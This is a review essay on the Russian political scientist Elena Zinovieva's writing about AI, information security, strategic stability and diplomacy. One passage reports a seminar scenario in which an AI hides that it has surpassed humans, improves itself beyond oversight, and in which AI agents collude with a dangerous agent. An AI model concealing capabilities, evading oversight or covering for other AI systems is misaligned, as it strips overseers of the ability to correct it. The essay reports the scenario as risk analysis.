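# Elena Zinovieva on artificial intelligence in international relations and security

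## Zinovieva's work and the idea of international information security

Elena Zinovieva is a Russian political scientist who studies how digital technology affects relations between states. She teaches at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations (MGIMO), the Russian Foreign Ministry's university and diplomatic school. Her main subjects are information security, internet governance and digital diplomacy. She turned to artificial intelligence (AI) later, and treats it mostly as a new instance of a problem she had already written about for a decade: states compete over a powerful technology without binding rules to restrain them, and a conflict that starts in computer networks may lead to war.

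All of this work uses the idea of international information security, the Russian diplomatic term for protecting states, and the peace between them, from harmful uses of information technology. The term covers what people read and watch as well as the networks that carry it, and Zinovieva later uses its categories to discuss AI.

### A scholar at the foreign ministry's university

In late 2023, when she edited the report that contains most of her writing on AI, Zinovieva was a professor in MGIMO's department of world political processes and deputy director of its Centre for International Information Security and Science and Technology Policy. The author's note to Zinovieva (2024), *Кибердипломатия в условиях обострения великодержавной конкуренции* ("Cyberdiplomacy amid Sharpening Great-Power Competition"), also gives her a professorship at HSE University in Moscow. A later guide to AI for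 university teachers, Baykov, Zinovieva and colleagues (2026), *Социально-гуманитарное образование перед вызовами искусственной социальности*, lists her as a professor in the same MGIMO department and chief researcher at MGIMO's Neuromarketing Laboratory, without mentioning the centre.

The centre had very close ties to the government. Andrei Krutskikh, who became its director in 2017, had chaired the UN's group of governmental experts on the subject, and from 2020 he also ran the foreign ministry's department for international information security. Around 2022, Zinovieva's superior at the university was therefore also the official in charge of the negotiations she wrote about. Her arguments may still be right, but this connection affects how to read them. Long stretches of her prose report what Russia "proceeds from" or "stands for", and it is often hard to tell this reporting from her own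 argument. Speaking to TASS, the Russian state news agency, about the UN convention against cybercrime, she called Russia "an intellectual leader in international information security cooperation".

### The works, and who wrote what

Zinovieva published *International Information Security* in 2013. Its successor, *International Information Security: Problems of Bilateral and Multilateral Cooperation* (2021), is the fullest statement of her views on the subject. *Теоретические и практические аспекты международной информационной безопасности в текущих условиях* (Fatykhov, 2024) reviews the 2021 book chapter by chapter. Dmitry Fatykhov was a degree candidate in Zinovieva's department and his review is friendly, so it is a better guide to the book's contents than to the strength of its arguments.

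Zinovieva then edited *International Information Security: Russia's Approaches* (2022) with Krutskikh and the English-language *Digital International Relations* (2023) with Andrey Baykov, MGIMO's vice-rector for research. She and Sergei Shitkov edited a separate Russian volume, also titled *Digital International Relations* and published in 2023. S. G. Volkova wrote the Russian volume's chapter on AI.

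The cyberdiplomacy article appeared in a 2024 issue, but the journal accepted it on 2 December 2022, two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its argument and most of its figures date from 2021 and 2022. It covers social networks, big data and the rules for state behaviour online, but AI is not one of its topics.

The remaining work is the report by Zinovieva, Tsvetkova and colleagues (2024), *«Цифра» и искусственный интеллект на службе дипломатии* ("Digital Technology and Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Diplomacy"). It describes events of November 2023 but treats 2024 as still to come, so it was evidently finished at the end of 2023. A later Russian preprint, *Искусственный интеллект на службе цифровой дипломатии*, cites it as a 2024 publication of 68 pages. Twelve people wrote the report, and they divided the work as follows.

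| Part | Subject | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Digital technology and diplomacy | Zinovieva |
| 1.1, 1.2 | Digital diplomacy of the great powers | Natalia Tsvetkova |
| 2.1 | International information security and internet governance | Zinovieva |
| 2.2 | International regulation of AI | Anna Sytnik, Anna Abramova, Alexandra Ulanova |
| 2.3 | Cryptocurrencies | Elina Sidorenko |
| 3.1 | Generative AI in diplomacy | Zinovieva, Sytnik, Tatiana Isaeva |
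| 3.2 | Online games and metaverses | Evgeny Uchaev, Maria Urueva |
| 3.3 | Big data in international studies | Nikolai Silaev, Vasily Taran |
| Conclusion | Competition, sovereignty and law | Zinovieva, Roman Reinhardt |

The division of authorship is especially important here because other people wrote most of the parts that are most obviously about AI. Tsvetkova, who heads American studies at St Petersburg State University's faculty of international relations, wrote the account of American AI policy. Sytnik, Abramova and Ulanova wrote the survey of AI regulation. Zinovieva wrote only about ten sentences on AI under her name alone, spread over the introduction and section 2.1. The rest of her case is in the two parts she co-wrote, where nobody outside the team can tell her sentences from her colleagues'.

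She has kept working on AI since, though little of that work concerns security between states. The programme that MGIMO (2025) issued for a conference in Moscow lists her lecture of 18 December 2025 on the human in the decision loop, ethics and control in the age of AI in international relations, but gives only the title. The 2026 teaching guide contains a section on the political bias of AI and digital sovereignty, but its title page names ten authors jointly, so that section cannot be assumed to be hers. She also supervised student conference papers by Kocherinsky (2025), *Международно-политические проблемы использования ИИ в военных целях*, on military uses of AI, and Dresvyanin (2025), *От Big Data к Big Power*, on AI and world politics, but the arguments in them are the students' own. Her commentaries for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, concern the UN's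 Global Digital Compact, the BRICS group, digital borders and Russian-American talks. Judging by her known publications, her case about AI and relations between states dates from late 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release.

### Wider than cybersecurity

The Russian term "international information security" covers more than "cybersecurity" as Western governments have traditionally used the word, because it has a psychological component as well as a technical one. Cybersecurity in this traditional sense means protecting computers, networks and data, so it covers an attack in which intruders break into a power company's network and cut off the electricity. International information security also covers a foreign intelligence service flooding a country's social networks with false stories before an election, even if no machine fails and no data leak.

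In the 2021 book, as Fatykhov summarises it, Zinovieva describes the two terms as rival "securitising discourses". To securitise something is to declare it a security threat and so claim the right to handle it by security means. Governments decide what counts as an information threat and how to respond. Russia and China define these threats broadly and Western states define them narrowly, so they have trouble agreeing even on what a treaty would cover.

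Zinovieva bases her case for a broad view of information security on the changes social networks brought. States used to dominate domestic political debate through administrative or economic control of the press. Platforms collect personal data and target messages at small groups of users, and foreign actors can now reach a population directly from abroad. An information war of this kind may take place during ordinary peaceful life without any visible sign.

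Fatykhov adds that Western states probably preferred the narrow term because it left them free to conduct psychological operations abroad. He offers no evidence for this, and a more ordinary explanation is that a treaty against harmful content would give every government that signed it a licence to censor. Zinovieva's own article includes an example of this concern. In April 2022 the Biden administration and 61 other states issued a Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which lists the blocking of global platforms by authoritarian governments among the threats to the internet. Zinovieva responds that the signatories make up less than a third of the UN's members, which is true but doesn't address the concern about censorship.

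The old contrast has also blurred. Fatykhov notes that the United States itself adopted a broader understanding of information security after its 2016 presidential election (he calls the foreign interference in that election "alleged"). Both sides now accept that content can be a weapon, but they still dispute who may police it. That seems to me the harder disagreement, because a better definition will not resolve it.

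### Technology as politics, and digital sovereignty

Zinovieva's security vocabulary draws on a theory of technology that she worked out in *Мирополитическая концептуализация международного научно-технологического сотрудничества* (2018). She argues for social constructivism, the view that technologies and social structures shape each other, and against technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. On the constructivist view, whoever develops a technology builds particular institutions and interests into it. Those institutions spread with the technology, and people attached to other arrangements resist.

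Zinovieva uses the internet as her test case. The US Defense Department's research agency paid for the early network. In November 1998, as other governments began asking for a say, the United States handed the system of domain names to ICANN, a non-profit organisation under American law. Zinovieva sees this as a way of keeping the network's central registry out of international control. She mistakenly writes that the Commerce Department kept its authority over ICANN through an agreement last extended on 30 September 2016. The government's contract for these functions expired that day. In section 2.1 of the later report, she makes the narrower and correct claim that the body now running the functions is registered in the United States and subject to its laws, which is enough to support her argument.

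If technology carries its makers' politics, depending on foreign technology is a problem for a state. The remedy is called digital sovereignty, which means a state's ability to control the networks, data and technology on its territory and to set its own digital policy. In the cyberdiplomacy article, Zinovieva explains it mainly by example. China has pursued it since 1996 and built the Great Firewall, which filters foreign internet traffic. The European Union has taken up "technological sovereignty", and Russia has made digital sovereignty official policy.

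She does not think this leads to sealed national networks, because supply chains still cross borders and the volume of data flowing between countries keeps growing. She also quotes a Russian diplomat and a European commissioner who say that sovereignty and openness can go together. By the end of 2023 her tone had hardened a little. In the conclusion she wrote with Reinhardt, the growth of digital sovereignty, which others call the fragmentation of the internet, "appears irreversible", though they add that globalisation will survive in a different form. Neither text addresses the fact that the control over networks that protects a population from foreign pressure also exposes it to pressure from its own government.

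### Three kinds of threat, and where AI fits

Russian doctrine divides the dangers into military-political, criminal and terrorist ones. Zinovieva and colleagues take their version of this list from the volume she edited with Krutskikh. It matches the three kinds of hostile actor in her 2021 book, which are states, criminal groups and terrorist organisations.

Her example of a military-political threat is Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iranian nuclear facilities around 2010 and that many attribute to Israeli intelligence. It got in on an infected USB stick, so the target did not need an internet connection. (According to Fatykhov's review, the worm entered the control system of the Bushehr power station, but the centrifuges it damaged were at the Natanz enrichment plant.) Her example of terrorism is the Islamic State group, which used the internet to spread propaganda, plan attacks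 and strike at information systems. Under crime, she covers the theft of personal data, online fraud, and the drug and arms markets of the dark web.

In section 2.1, Zinovieva ranks military-political uses of information technology as the greatest threat to peace and criminal uses as the greatest threat to the world economy. She calls terrorist use a "serious danger" but does not rank it. She argues that digital disputes between great powers could escalate into armed conflict. For the economic threat, she cites a figure of $9 trillion in damage to the world economy by 2025, which she presents as UN statistics and takes from a UN news item. That would be about a twelfth of the world's annual output. I would not rely on this figure, although the ranking is plausible enough without it.

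The scheme is also hard to apply in practice, because classifying an attack requires knowing who did it and why, and attackers in computer networks hide both. Zinovieva partly concedes this difficulty in the 2021 book, where she observes that some information weapons are cheap and simple enough for small states and private groups to use, and that companies, online communities and individuals matter more than they used to.

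Zinovieva discusses AI under the military-political heading of the scheme. She mentions it after cyber troops and "cognitive wars", points to autonomous weapons as a subject for regulation, and concludes that AI has become part of strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear powers have no incentive to strike first or to escalate a crisis. Her paragraphs on crime and terrorism do not mention AI, which is a little surprising for late 2023, when fraudsters were already cloning voices. In section 3.1 she and her co-authors describe AI as a defensive tool for finding extremist and terrorist posts on social networks. Sytnik, Abramova and Ulanova state most plainly, in section 2.2, that AI also threatens the psychological half of information security by making public opinion easier to manipulate.

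Under all three headings, the threat comes from someone who intends harm. An AI system that does damage because it malfunctions, or because it follows an instruction in a way nobody intended, doesn't obviously fit under any of them.

Zinovieva adds one danger that the triad lacks, which is that a country may use its technological dominance for political ends, such as putting pressure on developing states. She gives it a single sentence in section 2.1. In the conclusion, she and Reinhardt apply the idea to AI, accusing the United States of using its lead in generative AI and other technologies to build an environment that undermines the sovereignty of other states. This is the same argument as the one about ICANN, applied to language models instead of domain names. By this reasoning, depending on a foreign model is a security problem even when nobody attacks.

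## AI in great-power rivalry, war and strategic stability

If dependence on foreign technology is a danger even in peacetime, then AI is a form of state power, and states have a reason to fight over it. In two short passages of the late-2023 report, Zinovieva argues that digital technology now plays the role nuclear technology played in the last century. States compete for it, and those in the lead can turn their dominance into political pressure. Once armed forces adopt it, a digital dispute between great powers may become an armed conflict, so AI belongs in what she calls the global "equation" of strategic stability.

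Great-power rivalry and the military adoption of AI are easy to document. Zinovieva's conclusion depends on the step from a digital dispute to a war, but her text gives hardly any argument for it. Other Russian scholars have dealt with that step better.

### The nuclear analogy

In the report's introduction, Zinovieva writes that digital technologies and the internet play the role nuclear technologies played in the 20th century, as a strategic instrument that brings military leadership, economic growth and prestige abroad. She credits the idea to a 2021 paper by Andrei Bezrukov and three co-authors for the Valdai Club, a Russian discussion forum. For AI itself, she cites unnamed experts who expect a transformation on the scale of the internet's spread, and she does not compare it with nuclear weapons. The two comparisons are rather different because the internet reached almost everyone, while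 only nine states have nuclear weapons.

The claim about prestige holds up well. Stefanovich (2025) notes in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* that governments seem to build hypersonic missiles partly for status. After one successful test, India's defence minister announced that the country had joined a select group. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) points out that national prestige also drove American innovation policy during the Cold War.

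The nuclear analogy fits AI's growth less well, because the two technologies developed in opposite directions. Karasev (2020), of the Primakov Institute in Moscow, observes in *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* that civilian nuclear power grew out of weapons programmes, whereas the commercial market now drives AI and the military draws on it. This makes AI dual-use in an unusually strong sense. Software that recognises objects in ordinary photographs needs little change to find vehicles in drone footage, which is roughly how the Pentagon's Project Maven uses AI. A government that wanted to restrict the military version would have to regulate civilian industry as well.

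The analogy is weakest on control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It can do this because uranium and plutonium are scarce and inspectors can weigh them. In October 2026 Vadim Kozyulin, a chief researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, called a similar agency for AI unlikely, as RT (2026) reported in *Политолог: создание аналога МАГАТЭ для ИИ маловероятно*. His doubts are about verification, which he thinks is practically impossible because states may keep their most advanced work secret, the technology has many users and spreads quickly, and developers can build dual-use AI into many other systems.

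He may be too pessimistic about one part of this. Training the largest models takes data centres full of advanced chips, which inspectors could in principle count and which the United States already restricts for export to China. The count would not show what a model does, though, and inspectors could not recall a copy of the software once it had left the building. He and Heeks report a similar argument from the literature, that digital technologies are harder to contain geographically than missiles.

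The nuclear comparison supports Zinovieva's view of what is at stake but weakens the case for the binding international rules she wants for digital technology. Nuclear arms control relied on things that both sides could count, and she does not say how anyone would check compliance with rules on AI.

### Who gains

Zinovieva believes that digitalisation speeds the arrival of a multipolar world, in which several great powers share influence. She cites China's rapid build-up of digital capacity and Russia's growing strength as a "global cyber-power". She and Reinhardt conclude that China has reached a level comparable with the United States in breakthrough digital technologies and leads in some areas.

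The case for China is reasonable, though evidence from around the time of the report was less favourable. He and Heeks, who reviewed 62 academic publications on the idea of an "AI cold war", cite a count of notable machine-learning models in which the United States had 61 and China, in second place, had 15. Critics in their review recall the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when American officials feared Soviet leads that did not exist. They add that technology firms and defence contractors profit from such fears, and that a government that believes there is an arms race may start one.

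The case for Russia is much weaker. Zinovieva offers no evidence for it, and the closest the volume comes is Tsvetkova's chapter, where Russia ranks fourth or fifth in an index of digital diplomacy. That index covers diplomats' performance online and doesn't measure chips, data centres or models. By the model count, AI in 2023 looked like a contest between two countries, with one well ahead, rather than a multipolar one. However, He and Heeks warn that this two-sided picture hides what other countries, including those of the Global South, are doing.

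In her other claim about advantage, she writes with Sytnik and Isaeva that the first states to adopt AI will gain "first-mover advantages". The sentence concerns research, teaching and diplomatic practice, not weapons. A similar claim about military AI would need more support, and *A comparative analysis of the United States and China’s experience*, an article in a Russian university journal, gives reasons to doubt it. One is that the closer a military system is to civilian technology, the faster other companies can produce something similar, which shortens the lead. Another is that armed forces have to reorganise around a new technology before they benefit from it. During the Second World War the British navy used aircraft carriers only as auxiliaries to its battleships, while the United States and Japan built whole task forces around theirs.

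By that standard, the article finds, nobody has yet turned AI into a true military innovation, and most uses amount to better automation of existing equipment. It does document large-scale adoption. In 2016 the Pentagon flew a swarm of 103 drones that acted as one. China's armed forces have a doctrine of "intelligentised" warfare, under which AI is meant to become as important as information technology is today. According to the article, the United States and China are at parity in the number of advanced weapon systems under development, although secrecy and the use of civilian contractors hide much of the work.

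Zinovieva argues in the cyberdiplomacy article that the supply chains and data flows still connecting the rivals become a ground for conflict, above all over data. She does not explain the mechanism, but the American chip controls illustrate it. China relied on foreign chips, so Washington could withhold them. This is also the clearest case of the political pressure she warns about. But dependence can restrain rivals too. Stefanovich thinks the great powers might agree to leave some satellites alone because they rely on space more than anyone else does.

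### Escalation in three sentences

Zinovieva's whole argument that AI affects strategic stability is three sentences long, in section 2.1. She first mentions military AI and lethal autonomous systems, which are weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. She then names the main threat, the escalation of digital disputes into "real armed confrontation", and concludes from this that digital technology and AI are becoming factors in strategic stability.

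She describes escalation from digital disputes in general and gives AI no distinct role in it. She also does not explain why a government would answer a cyberattack with missiles, or why either side would use nuclear weapons. In her earlier article she makes a stronger claim with no fuller explanation, giving a "high" probability to a clash with conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction if states fail to build a regime of international information security. Four years later they have not built one, and no known cyber dispute has grown into a war between great powers. "High" was therefore too strong, although this record does not refute a warning about the long run.

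Zinovieva gives one example of digital communication bringing nuclear powers closer to war. She writes that in 2018, before talks on denuclearisation, Donald Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un exchanged threats and insults on Twitter, and both in effect raised the possibility of using nuclear weapons. Neither acted on the threat, but she sees a dangerous precedent for escalation through careless words on social networks. She attributes this risk to publicity, because leaders who negotiate in front of an audience compete for attention and may choose riskier tactics, and a polarised public leaves them less room to compromise.

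Zinovieva's story is partly wrong, because Kim did not tweet. He said in a televised New Year's speech that the nuclear button was on his desk, and Trump replied on Twitter that his own was bigger and that it worked. Only one side of the exchange was digital, and Kim's threat would have been just as public in 1975. The outcome doesn't support her argument either, since the two men met in Singapore that June. The episode does show that a platform lets a president issue a nuclear threat within minutes and without advisers, which is worrying. But no AI was involved, and neither side misread a machine or lost control of a weapon. Her claim about AI needs different evidence, because this is an example of reckless signalling between leaders.

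### How a digital dispute could reach nuclear weapons

The missing steps are in Karasev and Stefanovich, and what follows is their argument rather than Zinovieva's.

Karasev sets out two meanings of strategic stability. The older one dates from a joint American-Soviet statement of June 1990 and concerns only the incentive to strike first. A Russian-Chinese statement of 2016 replaced it with "global strategic stability", which includes the general state of international security. Zinovieva's "global equation" seems to follow the newer meaning, in which case the claim that AI belongs in it is almost trivially true, because anything important does. Under the older meaning, the claim would require showing that AI gives a nuclear power a reason to strike first.

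According to Karasev, Russia has a launch-on-warning posture, so it would fire its missiles on detecting an attack, before the enemy's warheads landed. Its leaders would have minutes to decide whether the warning was real. Stefanovich adds that hypersonic weapons further shorten the time to a target. Confusing information during those minutes is dangerous, and a faster response leaves less chance to notice a mistake. Karasev quotes Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, who conclude that at this level "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing".

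Stefanovich regards strikes on nuclear command and control, the ground and space systems that carry warnings and orders, as the greatest threat. Intrusions into these systems can turn a digital dispute directly into a nuclear one. If intruders enter the network behind a country's early-warning satellites, they may only want to spy, but the country has to consider that they may be about to disable its ability to detect an attack. Isolating such systems from the internet offers limited protection. Karasev cites a study of Britain's Trident submarines, which ran a modified version of Windows XP. Officials replied that a submarine at sea is cut off from outside networks, but an agent could plant malicious software during maintenance in port.

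Attackers are hard to identify, which makes this worse. Some may pose as a third state, and Karasev thinks such "false flag" attacks could set off an escalation that neither great power wanted. He also objects to governments publicly naming a culprit without producing evidence. His most concrete point is that the 2018 US National Cyber Strategy lists military force among the possible responses to a cyberattack and names Russia and China among the main adversaries. Zinovieva leaves out this link between networks and missiles.

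So far the danger comes from hacking, and AI adds to it in two ways. First, it may expose weapons that used to be safe. Missile submarines deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them all, and a country that expected autonomous sea drones to track its submarines would have more reason to fire early in a crisis. Second, AI may produce false results. Image-recognition systems can fail after tiny changes to a picture, and an adversary who knows how a system works can feed it misleading data or corrupt its training data. An officer who reasoned soundly from the result would then make the wrong decision.

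Both authors think AI could strengthen strategic stability as well as weaken it. Better analysis of sensor data could expose a false alarm sooner, which might be AI's most valuable use for a country that launches on warning. Karasev sees equal potential for either effect, and admits that any assessment is hypothetical because nobody had experience of these technologies in nuclear command when he wrote.

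Stefanovich thinks much depends on perception. American missile defences led Russia to develop new delivery vehicles, which the United States then cited to justify its own nuclear programme. He isn't a neutral judge of such cycles, and finds that Russia's hypersonic weapons have so far been mostly stabilising. But his point about perception holds despite his partiality, and it supports Zinovieva's argument. An AI system may upset the balance even if it doesn't work very well, as long as the other side believes it does.

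### Russia's votes and the question of human control

Zinovieva's government has opposed most attempts to regulate autonomous weapons at the UN. Russia voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, which passed by 152 votes to 4, and has opposed the resolutions that followed it. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in favour in one of these votes (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). In December 2024 only Russia and North Korea opposed a resolution on AI in the military domain. A year later Russia and the United States both voted against a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command.

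Russian diplomats say that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that autonomous weapons should be discussed in the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. Karasev records that in 2018 the head of the Russian delegation, Vladimir Yermakov, doubted that the group's work had much of a future while no functioning autonomous weapons existed and states could not agree what the term meant. The lack of working systems was a fair objection then, but it no longer holds. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes the growing use of autonomous weapons, especially drones, in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere.

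The convention's members decide by consensus, so Russia can block a result in the forum it prefers. The convention's review conference in November 2026 showed how this works. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked delegates from more than 120 countries to move towards a binding treaty. The meeting began with a dispute over the rights of observers, for which Arete News blamed Russia in its headline, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Four days later, Euronews also reported that Russia was stalling, in *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). The delegates finally approved a weakened agreement without binding limits and gave themselves two more years to work on rules, as Kommersant (2026) reported in *Переговоры ООН по автономному оружию завершились без обязывающих ограничений*.

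The United States, Britain, France and Germany also resisted binding rules, according to BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a short summary of a Guardian report. Russia does engage with AI at the UN. A few days after the conference, it won approval for its own AI resolution over Western resistance, according to its deputy representative in RT's *Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ в комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026). The resolution passed in the Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions. This record fits poorly with Zinovieva's picture of Russia as the state that seeks rules and the West as the side that avoids them, because the powers best placed to build AI weapons have mostly avoided binding limits on them.

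When Xi Jinping met Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, China gave some support to the American position that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained such an agreement.

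Writing before the Shenzhen meeting, Stefanovich called the American campaign for "meaningful human control" rather cynical, because the US military was planning to use AI in nuclear command and had hired Anduril to process satellite data, including data for early warning. This is not quite fair, since a person can still decide whether to launch when a computer sorts the warnings. He raises a better objection in a footnote that mentions officers who approve what a machine proposes, as with Israel's Lavender system for choosing targets in Gaza. A person who has a few minutes and sees only what the software shows may have little real control. Any promise of human control also faces the difficulty Kozyulin raised, that outsiders cannot inspect a nuclear command system to see who decides. And an agreement between the United States and China does not bind Russia, which has one of the two largest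 nuclear arsenals.

### AI without an enemy

This argument treats AI as something that states possess and use against one another. Yulia Tseshkovskaya started from a different fear, that AI systems could escape their builders' control, when she spoke at a seminar in December 2025. She is a member of the advisory board of the PIR Center (2025), a Russian arms control institute, which held the seminar with MGIMO.

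In her scenario, AI passes from narrow tasks to a general ability comparable to a human's, and then beyond it. A system that realises it has overtaken people may hide the fact. It then improves itself repeatedly, faster than anyone can follow, and by the time people notice, they may be unable to intervene. The system could be dangerous without hating anyone, because it could misinterpret the goals people gave it or pick up intermediate goals that conflict with human values. Tseshkovskaya said that aligning AI with those values remained an unsolved problem. When a student asked whether several AI agents might keep one another in check, she cited the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, that the agents might detect a dangerous aim in one of them and cooperate with that agent.

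Her account of this scenario gave no estimate of its likelihood, and she placed it within a dispute between "doomers", centrists and optimists. But the scenario casts doubt on Zinovieva's assumption that a state which leads in AI controls what it has built. If that assumption is wrong, digital sovereignty gives little protection, because a domestic system can escape control as easily as a foreign one. The race also becomes part of the danger, because a government convinced that early adopters win has a reason to cut short the testing that might reveal a problem.

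Tseshkovskaya did not draw that last conclusion. She ended by saying that states able to integrate AI fully into government and defence would gain significant strategic advantages, which is close to what Zinovieva and her co-authors had written two years earlier.

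## AI in information operations and diplomacy

Great powers also compete to influence the opinions of each other's citizens, and Zinovieva studied that contest long before she wrote about AI. In her cyberdiplomacy article, she explains that diplomats first took up social networks because foreign audiences could reply. The US State Department set up a Digital Outreach Team in 2006 to improve the country's image online, and other foreign ministries followed. Readers commented on posts and shared them, so a ministry could see how people reacted to its message and adjust it. She cites as a success the Russian embassy in London, which won a following in the late 2010s with jokes and irony.

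In her account, this dialogue gave way to a struggle over narratives, the long-running stories states use to explain events and assign blame. After the Arab Spring of 2011, scholars increasingly described digital diplomacy as information warfare. Platforms sharpened the conflict by showing users posts that confirmed their views. During the pandemic, so many false stories about the virus circulated that the World Health Organization spoke of an "infodemic". Zinovieva argues that users stopped trusting what they read, posted less and tried to spend less time on social networks, and that digital diplomacy lost influence as a result. This is one reason she wants diplomats to work on rules for digital space as well as on their own posts.

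The loss of trust is plausible, but her evidence that diplomacy lost its audience is thin. She cites a 2022 event at the University of Southern California as evidence of users' fatigue, but her own article reports that the number of people with social-network accounts rose by 13% in a year, to 4.2 billion. Natalia Tsvetkova's chapter in the later report has a better example, in which a large audience brought little influence. The Chinese news agency Xinhua had more than 12 million followers on Twitter, but other users quoted its posts only a few dozen times.

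Tsvetkova is less careful about Russia. Its international broadcasters published 22,000 Twitter posts in the nearly fourteen months before 24 February 2022 and 36,000 in the following twelve weeks. She treats this as evidence that Russian views reached more people abroad, but it only shows that the channels posted more. She also says that Russian messages improved Turkish attitudes to Russia, but one of the two reports she cites, an Al-Monitor poll, seems from its headline to have found that people in Turkey saw Russia's role as negative.

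### What generative AI adds

In section 2.2 of the report, Sytnik, Abramova and Ulanova warn that anyone who wants to manipulate the public can now use generative AI to create convincing text, images or video from scratch and at any scale. They also expect chatbots to change how people find information, because their short answers compete with search engines and Wikipedia. This second change may matter more in the long run, because chatbot users may read one summary and stop there instead of seeing several sources side by side, as they would with a search engine.

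Tsvetkova adds the idea of "personalised disinformation", a term she takes from American debates for the use of AI to write a different falsehood for each user based on their preferences. This would automate a practice Zinovieva's article already describes, in which states address human rights defenders, patriots and opponents of vaccination separately, using different value judgements for each group.

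Neither chapter measures how well AI persuades people. Zinovieva's point about lost trust suggests a limit, since people who already doubt what they see online may be harder to fool, though they may also dismiss true reports more easily. The effect on cost is much clearer, because a language model can do most of the work that used to require a staff of writers who knew the target country's language and quarrels.

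Pashentsev and colleagues (2024), a separate Russian research group, give more attention to psychological harm in *Злонамеренное использование ИИ и вызовы информационно-психологической безопасности в странах БРИКС*, a report on malicious uses of AI in the BRICS countries. They describe an experiment with MegaSyn, a neural network for designing medicines. Researchers used it to search for the most toxic substances instead, and within six hours it had listed 40,000 candidates. Evgeny Pashentsev suggests that someone could repurpose other models in the same way to find effective means of damaging public consciousness. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a computer can estimate how toxic a molecule is, but nobody has a comparable score for damage to a society's thinking.

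Pashentsev also counts deliberately distorted claims about AI as a threat in themselves, including the claim that robots will soon take every job and rule over people. He is right that panic can do harm. But a government that adopted this definition could treat an honest warning about AI as a hostile information operation. The broad Russian concept of information security has long had the same problem.

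### Do models take their country's side?

Sytnik, Abramova and Ulanova expect AI to divide the internet further, because models from different countries will describe the world differently. They attribute these differences partly to the training data and partly to training on human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers by how helpful and acceptable they find them, and developers then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones those people preferred.

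The three authors conclude that this phase depends on the outlook of the country or region where the developers work. The Chinese company Baidu trained its chatbot Ernie on China's "sovereign" internet. The authors think it very likely that Ernie and the American ChatGPT could give different answers about the causes of the trade war between China and the United States, but they do not report asking either chatbot.

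Tsvetkova concludes that the country whose model becomes most popular will be able to press its position on users everywhere. As evidence, she claims that seven American AI companies promised the Biden administration in July 2023 that their models would not spread information discrediting the US political system. The commitments the White House published contain no such promise. They cover matters such as safety testing, protection against theft and labels for AI-generated content.

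*Искусственный интеллект как фактор трансформации международных отношений* (Shtrykova and Fedorov, 2026), a review of writing on AI in foreign policy, reports better evidence of slant. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tested several widely used language models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios and 60,000 questions. All the models were more likely to recommend firm action in a crisis to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. They also leaned towards cooperation, especially when the question concerned American or British policy. The researchers attributed the leaning towards cooperation to the models' historical data, which often mentions international institutions led by the West.

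This supports part of the argument in section 2.2. Models carry political assumptions from their data, and their advice changes with the name of the country. But the result concerns the country a model is advising, while Sytnik, Abramova and Ulanova write about the country that built the model. The test does not show that Chinese models favour China or that American models favour the United States.

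Another exercise in the same review bears more directly on that and counts mildly against them. At the 2025 Munich Security Conference, the research group FP Analytics asked 28 experts to predict the results of an imaginary security conference organised by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It gave the same task to ChatGPT and to DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and the two models gave broadly similar answers. The experts named a wider range of more specific possibilities. A single exercise is weak evidence, and a subject that Beijing censors, such as the status of Taiwan, would be a harder test.

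### Data colonialism

Sytnik, Abramova and Ulanova also describe an economic inequality that they call digital, data or AI colonialism. Language models need enormous amounts of text to learn to predict the next word well, and rich countries and large companies hold most of the necessary resources. A popular product attracts more users, whose activity supplies more data, so the leader's advantage grows. Poorer countries provide low-paid workers who label the data.

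The mechanism is credible, although the authors give no figures for wages or data flows. But it is hard to reconcile with their argument about national outlooks. If workers in poor countries do much of the labelling and rating, an American model's preferences cannot simply reflect those of American raters. The company's written instructions to those workers probably matter more, and an outsider looking for political bias would need to read them.

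The inequality is not only between South and North. The authors note with approval that Yandex, the Russian technology company, has an advantage in collecting Russian-language data. Yandex also serves users in Central Asia, so by their reasoning it gains from those users' data just as Google gains from users elsewhere. Digital sovereignty offers little help to a country too poor to train its own model, because it can only choose whose model to depend on.

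### AI as a diplomat's assistant

In section 3.1 of the report, Zinovieva, Sytnik and Isaeva describe AI as an office tool for diplomats, with some uses already in place by late 2023. Chatbots answered citizens' consular questions, and the Russian Foreign Ministry used AI to screen visa applications. Chinese diplomats used it to work through scenarios of international events. IBM had built an assistant for trade negotiators that searched existing agreements for the rules on where a product counts as made.

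The three authors expect generative AI to take over much of the routine diplomatic work. It could summarise long documents, translate, analyse legal texts, and assemble the file a delegation takes into a negotiation. Programs trained in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, could model how talks might develop and suggest an approach. Diplomats could also use AI to follow public opinion on social networks and to write posts quickly. These last two uses are close to what section 2.2 warns about, because a ministry that can track a foreign public's mood and write messages to suit it has most of what it needs for an influence campaign.

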